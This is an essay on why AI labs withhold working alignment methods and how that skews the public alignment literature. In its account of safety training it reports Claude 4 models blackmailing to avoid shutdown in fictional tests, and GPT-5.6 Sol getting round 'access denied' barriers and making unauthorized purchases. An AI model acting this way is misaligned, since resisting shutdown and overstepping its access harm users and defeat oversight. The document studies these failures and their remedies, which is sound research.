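# Withheld AI Training and Safety Methods and Their Effect on the Public Alignment Literature

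## Alignment research, publication and the kinds of withholding

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and keep to the limits that its developers intend. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs also contribute to the public alignment literature, the papers, reports, posts and code on alignment that anyone can read. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI and found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

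University researchers, independent groups and governments rely on the public alignment literature to learn which methods work, but AI labs know more than they publish. The resulting gaps do little damage if they are random. They do more if a lab practises selective non-publication, which means deciding whether to publish a result based on what the result is. Even a careful reader of everything available can then reach the wrong conclusions.

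### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts. Few developers document the whole process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents it for six models. The largest, with about 375 billion weights, is a convenient example.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The K2 Team then trained it the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a stage that developers call mid-training. By the end the model has most of its knowledge, but it is a poor assistant because it only predicts text.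 It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, briefly defines the usual techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good responses to example prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without using a reward model.

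Reinforcement learning also works without human judgements when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. The model tries a task, a rule-based checker marks the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A score for the final answer alone is called an outcome reward, and a score for each step of the reasoning is called a process reward.

Labs combine these training methods in different ways. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on supervised examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, in areas such as search and tool use, then merged them and trained the merged model on supervised examples.

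### Where alignment methods enter

Anthropic says its alignment training researchers develop "methods, environments, and datasets" for training its model Claude. An environment is a simulated task in which the model acts and receives a score. An alignment method can therefore be a set of well-chosen examples rather than a clever algorithm, and developers can apply it at almost any stage of training.

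Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give an unusually full account of this from inside Anthropic. The Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios, for instance to avoid being shut down. The team found remedies at three points:

1. They trained the model on documents written to resemble pretraining text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and others were stories about AI systems acting well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
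2. They added supervised examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This brought misbehaviour in the tests close to zero, although in the tests it was the model, and not a user, that faced the dilemma.
3. They changed the reinforcement learning environments by adding descriptions of software tools, which the model did not need for the task. Misbehaviour fell substantially here too.

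Developers can also start alignment training earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic texts into the data at this stage improves a model's later alignment and complements post-training, with little loss of general ability.

Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail largely to a gap in the Claude 4 alignment data. The vast majority of that data was ordinary chat that included no examples of a model using tools. Someone who knew only that Anthropic "used RLHF" would not have known about this gap.

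### Forms of disclosure

A lab can make a method public in several forms, and they differ in what an outsider can do with them.

| Form | What it usually holds | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method, an experiment and its results | Whether the comparison is sound and, given enough detail, whether the effect appears again |
| Blog post | Anything from a full recipe to an announcement | As much as a paper at best, and very little at worst |
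| System card, a report that a lab issues with a new model | Test results, known weaknesses and safeguards | Whether the released model behaves as reported, but seldom why |
| Code | The procedure in a form that a computer can run | What exactly the procedure does, and whether it works on another model |
| Model weights | The finished model | Its behaviour, its internal workings and its response to further training, but not the training that produced it |

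A developer can release a model's weights and still leave much of its training undocumented. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining. Releases that offered weights and little else met 5.19 requirements on average, while those with substantial code and data met 16.07. Part of this difference results from the method, because the study used access to code and data both to group the releases and to score them. Even so, none of the 27 releases in the weights group gave access to its training code.

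The K2 Team, at the open end of the range, released 380 checkpoints (copies of its models saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Outsiders can use such material to find the training stage at which a behaviour first appeared, or to change one part of that stage and rerun it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders depend mostly on papers, posts and system cards to study them. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), but DeepLearning.AI's report *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies ran a wide range of evaluations on their main models but often gave outsiders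 limited insight into how these worked. European law has added another form of disclosure, a public summary of training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data used to train the model.

### A result and the method behind it

A lab can publish a result without publishing the method that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results but discloses much less about the methods behind them.

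One test in the card places the model in an office task just after it has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of trials, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had ended, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to practice on the test. Another set of tests used realistic workplace software and counted outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. The rate of these outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4% without added instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

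These gains are large, but the card's section on alignment training is a single paragraph. In it, OpenAI says it teaches the model its Model Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave, through "a large and varied set of examples", and also teaches it to think through concrete difficulties. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. *Path to Astra* (2026), an OpenAI post from the same week, credits several lines of work, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning.

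These descriptions usefully show that training can greatly reduce the problem, but outsiders could not reproduce the training from them or tell whether the pretraining data, the examples or the grading contributed most to the improvement. OpenAI was more specific about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. It said that it trains the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

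*Teaching Claude Why* withholds much less. Kutasov and colleagues list the six steps they used to produce their advice conversations and report what happened when they left steps out. Including the last step, in which Claude rewrites each response to fit the constitution better, lowered the misbehaviour rate from 19% to about 1%. Another team could use the same procedure to test whether the pattern holds on a model with public weights. The record is still partial, because the post credits Claude's improvement to "a number of more prosaic improvements" in data, environments and rewards as well as to the techniques it describes.

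### Four things a lab may withhold

Labs hold back different kinds of material, and the consequences differ.

Some withholding concerns methods that failed. Anthropic first tried the obvious fix for the blackmail problem, which was to train Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined temptations very like those in the tests. The misbehaviour rate dropped only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues published this result. If they had withheld it, as researchers in many fields do with disappointing results, other teams could have spent months on the same idea.

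The subject here is hidden successes, which are methods that work and are known to a lab but have not been published. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its new model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of cybersecurity tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed the improvement to "new training techniques" that the post does not describe. This is a mild case because OpenAI at least announced the success. When a lab also withholds the result, outsiders have nothing to cite, so clean examples are scarce almost by definition.

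A lab may also withhold a finding that embarrasses it. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who said he had met pushback there when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. But Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in the same discussion that the company publishes most of its research on such risks, though he allowed that his own experience might not be typical. Labs do publish some unflattering results. For example, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that some of the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse.

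Finally, some information could help an attacker. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Few people would want the methods published, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish them.

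These kinds of withholding overlap in practice. A full description of how OpenAI trained Astra to refuse cyberattack requests might help a rival build a safer model, but it might also help an attacker look for gaps in Astra's refusals. It is hard for outsiders to tell which concern weighed more, or whether either did. The LessWrong essay's author suspects that most unpublished safety work has more mundane causes, such as the time it takes to write research up. A successful result is equally absent from the public literature whether a company guards it or nobody found time to write it up.

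### Missing results and mistaken readers

Statisticians use the term "file-drawer effect" for the bias that arises when studies that found nothing stay unpublished. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug and one of them, by luck, sees an improvement. If only that team publishes, the drug looks effective.

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed some filter. Someone who estimates investment fund returns from the funds that still exist will guess too high, because the worst performers have closed.

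In both examples the missing cases are failures, so the reader ends up too hopeful. If labs instead withhold the methods that work best, the public record keeps the failures and the methods that seemed too weak or ordinary to protect, which makes alignment methods as a class look worse than they are. Both kinds of omission can affect the same literature at once, and the size of the resulting error depends on how much each removes.

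The LessWrong essay points out that external researchers must guess what the labs are doing to choose a useful project. They may repeat work that a lab has already finished, or avoid an obvious direction because they wrongly assume that a lab is already pursuing it.

If the best methods are missing from the public record, its readers might think a problem is unsolved when one company has largely solved it. They might also dismiss a whole family of methods because every published attempt disappointed, even though an unpublished change to the data or the grading had made them work.

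## Why a lab holds back a method that works

When researchers at a lab find an alignment method that works, the lab has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing builds the lab's reputation, attracts recruits who want the wider field to see their work, and gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. It also benefits the public, because other developers can use the method to make their models safer. But rivals can use it to compete, staff must spend time writing it up, journalists may focus on the problem it addresses, and someone may misuse the details.

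*On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one of Anthropic's lead researchers as saying that people there are "generally very free to publish things", but that teams often weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Earlier, in late 2023, another employee said that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, though it didn't publish everything.

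### How competition changes the decision

Whether a lab gains by publishing a method can depend on how long rivals would need to work it out themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that a paper would bring a lab $5 million in reputation and easier recruiting but cost $1 million in staff time. The method is worth $2 million a month to the lab for as long as rivals lack it. If rivals would work it out in a month anyway, publishing costs the lab $2 million in lost advantage and leaves it $2 million ahead. If they would need a year, the lost advantage is $24 million, so the lab withholds the method.

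Now suppose competition tightens, so that customers switch more readily to whichever model is best and the advantage is worth $6 million a month. Even a one-month lead is then worth more than the paper.

By this reasoning, a lab is most likely to withhold the methods that help most and that rivals would take longest to find. The calculation includes the benefit to the public only if the lab's leaders choose to count it. If they valued that benefit at $25 million, they would publish in the first situation even if it meant losing a year's lead.

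### Spillovers and secrecy in other industries

Economists call the benefit that rivals draw from a firm's published research a spillover. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that firms produce more research when they use it themselves and less when rivals use it. In their 2020 draft of the paper, they set out the trade-off as a sum that a firm does for each extra piece of research:

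net gain = saving in the firm's own product development − profit lost because rivals can develop products more cheaply − cost of the research

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center is an example of both effects. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from many of its discoveries, but the laser printer repaid Xerox's investment, at least for a time.

Arora and colleagues measured the trade-off using data on 3,807 American manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015. They matched about 800,000 scientific articles by these firms with the patents that cited them. They counted citations from a firm's own patents as use of its research and citations from rivals' patents as spillovers, giving more weight to rivals that sold similar products.

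In the researchers' simplest comparison, a 10% rise in citations by rivals went with about 0.7% fewer articles from the firm. This probably understates the effect, because a promising field attracts both more research by the firm and more patents by its rivals. To address this, the researchers used differences in state tax credits, which change how much rivals invent but not how promising the science is. The estimated drop roughly doubled, to 1.4%. They don't claim either figure establishes cause and effect.

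The case for firms to publish their research weakened between 1990 and 2015. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a firm's research was cited equally often by its own patents and by rivals' patents in 1990, but twice as often by rivals' patents by 2015. Over the same period, the number of articles relative to sales fell by about 60%. Arora and colleagues roughly estimated that changes in who used the research could account for up to 40% of that fall. This is probably too high, because they multiplied estimates suited to small changes by very large changes, including a 350% rise in citations by rivals. Compounding the same estimates gives a net fall in articles of about 13%, so use by rivals seems to be a modest part of the explanation.

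They also found that articles cited by a firm's own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other firms' patents, while the rest received 0.1. Research that is useful to the firm tends to be useful to other firms too, so a firm has the most reason to protect its best results.

The study uses articles to measure research, so it can't distinguish firms that did less research from firms that kept more of it secret. Frontier labs are not doing less research. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If these labs respond to spillovers, they are more likely to do so by keeping results secret than by doing less research.

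Patents, the usual alternative to secrecy, give an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the invention, but many firms don't find them very useful. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports results from a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, managers said that secrecy had been effective for about 51% of their new products, compared with 35% for patents. For new manufacturing processes, the figures were about 51% and 23%.

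Someone who uses a finished model can't see how its developers trained it, so a company that patented a training method would struggle to prove that a rival had copied it. Patenting the method would also reveal it to every rival. Patents are strongest in the life sciences, which may help explain why, as Arora and colleagues note, corporate publishing has declined least there.

A firm also gives away much more by publishing when others can build on its work quickly. The same researchers quote Odlyzko, formerly of Bell Labs, on two cases. Around 1950, hardly anyone outside Xerox was working on xerography, so the company had years to patent related techniques. After IBM researchers announced their discovery of high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, other groups made important further discoveries within a few weeks.

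### The safety-hoarding argument

Safety methods might be an exception, because every lab has an interest in preventing its rivals' models from causing a disaster. Volvo set a precedent in the car industry when it let other manufacturers use its patented safety belt for free.

*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that labs may practise "safety hoarding", delaying the publication of important safety research for commercial gain. Corporate customers want reliable models, so a lab may not want to share the methods that make its own model reliable. If governments pass stricter laws, a lab that already has the methods to comply can win customers from those that don't. A lab might also wait to publish until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit.

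The essay gives a less obvious motive. A lab may find a method that works but costs too much to use in its products. Publishing it would invite the question of why the lab doesn't use it. A method withheld for this reason would be a hidden success, even though competition played no part in the decision.

Other pressures discourage labs from publishing problems more than solutions. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it was much harder there to publish a problem without a solution. One reader recalled that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic reported its blackmail tests, and thought the company was being punished for its openness. These pressures can also discourage labs from publishing successful methods, since a paper about a remedy usually has to describe what went wrong.

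The author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, and allows that mundane causes such as lack of time may be enough to explain it. The author also acknowledges that waiting to publish until public opinion changes could backfire, because a reputation takes years to build and another lab may publish the same result first, but still leans toward thinking that a result makes a bigger impression once the public cares.

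A commenter on the essay raised the more basic objection that customers don't pay for lower catastrophic risk. Buyers care whether a model makes mistakes in their own business. But a catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever company's model they had chosen, so each buyer bears only a tiny share of the risk their choice adds. The commenter compared this to companies caring too little about their greenhouse gas emissions.

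The author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks wastes the customer's money, and might also signal much greater danger. The commenter accepted the example but pointed out that even a perfectly altruistic customer would have no reason to reward a lab for doing safety research and not for publishing it.

The objection narrows the argument but does not defeat it. Labs have the strongest commercial reason to guard methods that also make their products more reliable, such as those that stop a model from cheating on tasks or making unauthorised purchases. They have little commercial reason to guard methods that would matter only in a catastrophe, though they also have little commercial reason to look for them.

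### Crash data from self-driving cars

The best evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive asset comes from another industry, self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations who worked with safety data. They held the interviews in 2023 to explore why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes that could make everyone's cars safer.

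Earlier research had often pointed to privacy as an obstacle to sharing data. The interviewees thought companies could overcome this, and most of them already blurred the faces of people on the road. They also agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area were driving around collecting the same data over and over.

The main obstacle to sharing crash records was what rivals could learn from them. The records can reveal which events a company treats as dangerous, how it built its machine learning systems and where its cars still fail. They can also raise questions about legal liability. One interviewee's team had realised that a person lying on the ground was a good indicator of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, and used this to define such events. A rival with access to the data might learn to do the same.

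This knowledge was also expensive. One interviewee described an in-house team of 600 to 700 data labellers. Some interviewees were more open to collaborations in which companies train a shared model without handing over their records, as one would expect if competition is the real obstacle.

Alignment data could reveal similar information. Part of Anthropic's fix for blackmail by its models was a set of well-chosen examples. A lab that released all such examples would show its rivals which failures it had found and how it had tried to correct them.

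But the study is small. Sandhaus and colleagues found interviewees through their own professional networks, and these people worked with the data but did not necessarily decide whether to share it. Cars also differ from language models in ways that strengthen the incentive to hoard. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that car buyers already demand safety and that companies can't put self-driving cars on the road until they show that the cars are safe. The study makes safety hoarding at AI labs more plausible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

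### Good reasons to withhold

Some methods are information hazards. If a lab finds a reliable way past the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, publishing the details would immediately help attackers. The case for secrecy is weaker when the method is a defence, unless describing it also shows how to defeat it.

A method that makes models safer can also make them more capable. Researchers developed RLHF, the training method based on human comparisons, partly as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, which funded more capabilities research. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might likewise suggest ways to make a model more efficient. A commenter on the LessWrong essay thought the same problem affected much of the labs' work on scalable oversight, the supervision of models on tasks that people can't easily check.

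A lab might withhold such a method because it sincerely doesn't want to speed up a dangerous race. It might also want to keep the extra capability for itself. Both motives lead to the same decision, and the people making it may not know which one they acted on.

Another concern is that publications could contaminate training data. The alignment researcher Alex Turner has suggested that a model trained on many texts about AI systems misbehaving may become more likely to misbehave, an effect he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". *Alignment Pretraining* offers some support for the idea, finding that synthetic texts in the pretraining data can improve a model's behaviour. But Turner doesn't think researchers should stop publishing. He doubts that their silence would make much difference among trillions of words of other text, and suggests that developers filter their training data instead.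 The concern also applies more to descriptions of misbehaviour than to methods that prevent it.

The most ordinary reason is that much useful work would make a dull paper. An engineer might fix a badly designed reward, remove some misleading examples and adjust a published technique to suit the lab's model. None of these changes seems worth weeks of writing, especially when the next model is due soon, but together they may matter more than a novel algorithm. A lab may also delay publishing an early result to avoid causing a false alarm.

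Withholding methods may even have some benefit. If labs can't copy each other's methods, each must build its own safety team, whose members may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. But the harm seems to outweigh this benefit when a lab with a weak safety team releases a model that a rival's method would have made safer.

### How to tell the motives apart

A lab's explanation for withholding a method is weak evidence of its motive, because "we were worried about misuse" sounds better than "we didn't want to help our competitors". Outsiders can learn more from the lab's behaviour.

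| What to look at | If the lab is protecting a lead | If it is preventing harm | If it lacks time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sharing with other labs | It refuses | It shares with labs that it trusts | It shares rough notes |
| Timing of publication | After rivals have caught up | After a defence exists, if at all | When staff are free, if at all |
| Which results stay secret | Those that most improve its products | Those that would most help an attacker | Mostly small or routine ones |
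| Access for outside researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement | As little as possible | Enough to check the method | Whatever staff have already written down |

Private sharing is the most useful of these tests. A lab that fears misuse by criminals can still tell another lab's safety team about a defence, directly or through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. If it refuses, competition becomes a more likely explanation.

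The test works less well for methods that raise capability, because even a lab that sincerely fears a race would keep those from its rivals. It works best for a method that makes models safer, adds little to their capability and would not help an attacker. Outsiders also need some way to learn whether the lab shared the method.

Timing can suggest why a lab withholds a method. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers looks more like an attempt to protect a lead than to prevent harm, since a hazard seldom expires on a fixed date. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic findings to the US government first, as a company trying to prevent harm would.

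### What departing staff take with them

Secrecy can make it harder to recruit and keep researchers. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve of these staff for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's researchers say that tighter publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's attractions.

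It is hard to know how much this mattered. Current and former employees also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Many of those who left joined other companies that also keep research secret, so the freedom to publish can't have been everyone's main concern.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the August 2026 report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60% to three competitors. Nolan gives no figure for universities, but it can't be more than the remaining 40%, which presumably also includes people who joined other companies or founded their own.

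Researchers who leave a lab take knowledge with them. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from copying documents, but they will still remember which approaches worked and which wasted months. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". It suggests that this mainly helps labs that are close to each other and probably doesn't reach labs in China.

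A researcher who moves to a rival lab can use what she knows at once, and her new employer has the same commercial reasons not to publish it. At a university, she would have more reason to publish but might lack the computing power to demonstrate the method on a large model. Her old confidentiality agreement could also prevent her from describing it.

Staff moves therefore shorten the lead that a lab gains from secrecy, which ought to make publishing more attractive. But they help researchers outside the industry much less. A method can become widely known at several frontier labs while the problem it solves still appears unsolved in the public alignment literature.

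## Evidence that the labs disclose less

A lab with strong reasons to withhold its best alignment methods may still publish them, so incentives alone don't show that labs disclose less than they once did. Outsiders also have company statements and rules, accounts from staff, and counts of papers and disclosed facts, and most of this evidence points towards less openness. But little of it measures alignment methods directly, and the most striking figure probably exaggerates the decline at the leading labs.

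### OpenAI's changing position

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It also committed itself to getting the whole AI community to adopt research on making advanced AI safe.

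OpenAI could therefore publish less overall and still be consistent with the Charter, but not if it published less safety research. The Charter also didn't mention competition as a reason to publish less.

Five years later, OpenAI did give that reason in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

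OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's results than about how it trained the model. It published scores on dozens of exams, an account of how it had predicted some of the model's abilities from far smaller models, and a long system card on risks. It credited its alignment training with making the model more factual and better behaved, but told readers who wanted to reproduce that training little more than the name of a broad family of methods.

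OpenAI included "training method" in its list of omissions, so it withheld its alignment training along with the other listed details. It did not separate details that might help a rival from those that might help someone do harm. It planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles*, a newer statement of the company's principles (Altman, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would work with other companies and governments on new risks and would be transparent about changes to its operating principles. Unlike the Charter, which has a line about sharing safety research, the statement doesn't mention publishing research. This is weak evidence, because a short statement leaves out many things a company still intends to do.

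### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

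DeepMind's best-known change was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to two people quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

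One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and rivals including OpenAI built their models on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher who said that DeepMind now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out".

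DeepMind defended its policy, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind tightens research release amid AI competition*. The company could also cite its output, since Strauss and colleagues counted more safety and reliability papers from DeepMind between January 2020 and March 2025 than from any of six leading American universities.

An embargo keeps a successful method out of the public literature for six months, after which anyone can use it, while a permanently blocked method may never appear. Even a six-month delay can matter, since a rival may train a new model in the meantime and outside researchers may choose their next project without knowing about the method.

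DeepMind also held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding such results makes a company look better than it is. The article also reports that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in the models of its rival OpenAI.

As reported, the rules depend on whether a paper is strategic, not on whether it concerns safety. A paper on preventing models from cheating during training might count as strategic if its method would also make Gemini a better product. Outsiders don't know how DeepMind has applied the rules to such papers, or how many it has delayed.

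### Accounts from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, gave conflicting impressions of how freely the company's staff can publish safety research. Anthropic staff described considerable freedom to publish.

These accounts could all be true, because a researcher sees what happens to her own team's papers and hears about only a few others, so two people at the same company can have different experiences. Former employees may speak more freely than current ones, and people who left over a dispute may be more likely to speak at all. A dozen such accounts would help show what kinds of pressure exist, but not how much research goes unpublished.

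A dispute in October 2026 raised the related question of how freely safety researchers can share information with outsiders. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

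The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

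Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what rules applied to it. The dispute is about communication with an evaluator, so it is little evidence of OpenAI's rules for publishing papers. It matters to publication mainly because, if the researchers' fear is justified, colleagues may stop proposing papers that they expect managers to dislike, and this wouldn't show up in formal rules or records of rejected papers.

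### Missing facts about notable models

Counts of disclosed information avoid some of the problems with staff accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Epoch chooses models such as those that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are highly cited.

The list has 95 models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without their training code and made the code open source for only 4. The training code for the other 11 had restricted or unclear terms. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased training code.

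Several of the models that took the most resources to train also have no published figures for the number of parameters (weights), the amount of training data or the length of training. These include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for about three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth in model size, because some of the largest developers no longer report the number. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used in training without a developer's help, and those estimates have kept rising. Outsiders have no such independent measure for most alignment methods.

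Published training code could have become less common without any company becoming more secretive. This would happen if companies that never released their code made up a growing share of those producing notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, including 19 from OpenAI alone. Universities produced one, and collaborations and other organisations produced the rest.

Training code is also of limited use when a method depends mainly on the choice of examples, as Anthropic's fix for blackmail did.

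### How far transparency scores fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports a sharper change. Each year, a team of academic researchers scores companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether a company has disclosed a particular piece of information. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Most of the indicators changed in the 2025 edition, so the drop of nearly a third in a year does not show that companies became that much less open. Of the 2025 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and only 9 were unchanged.

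They also deliberately made some indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised during post-training. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore lose the point.

The way the researchers collected information also changed. For the 2024 edition, 14 companies submitted reports on their practices, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Only 7 companies submitted reports in 2025. The researchers scored another 6, including Anthropic, using information they found themselves with help from an AI agent. Some of the companies were new to the index, including xAI, which scored just 14.

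Changes in individual companies' scores are more informative than the average, because they aren't affected by the arrival of new companies.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Submitted a report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lost about 8 points on average, less than half the 18-point fall in the headline figures. Anthropic's loss could easily result from the stricter indicators and the missing report.

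OpenAI's loss of 14 points is harder to dismiss. The company submitted a report in both years, and Amazon lost only 2 points under the same new indicators. Those indicators may have suited Amazon better, but OpenAI had also fallen relative to other companies over a longer period. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and Meta fell from first to last.

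Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had previously published, which changes in the indicators can't explain. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Even a perfectly consistent index would be a poor measure of how openly companies share alignment methods. Companies can earn points for disclosing their water use, organisation charts and largest government contracts. About seven of the 100 indicators directly cover training stages, objectives and code, or safety measures added in post-training. One covers which safety measures a company used, and another covers whether it tested their effect. A company could earn both points without explaining how to train another model in the same way.

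### Counts of published papers

A fall in the number of papers might seem like more direct evidence. Strauss and colleagues collected papers on generative AI by researchers at five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. They took most of the papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and added work from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among those institutions.

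They found some evidence that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite two possible explanations: the competition described in the *Financial Times* report, and DeepMind's shift from a pure research lab to one that also builds the Gemini product. Researchers who spend their time on a product may write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing.

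Publications also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Washington. Universities have no lead over commercial rivals to protect, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. The database may have been slow to add recent papers, which would have lowered the 2024 counts for every institution.

This fall covers all research on generative AI, but the companies' work on alignment and testing seems to have grown noticeably faster. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers in the collection, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, safety papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. If a company were hiding safety research more than other research, its share of safety papers would be expected to fall, though doing more safety work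 could also raise that share.

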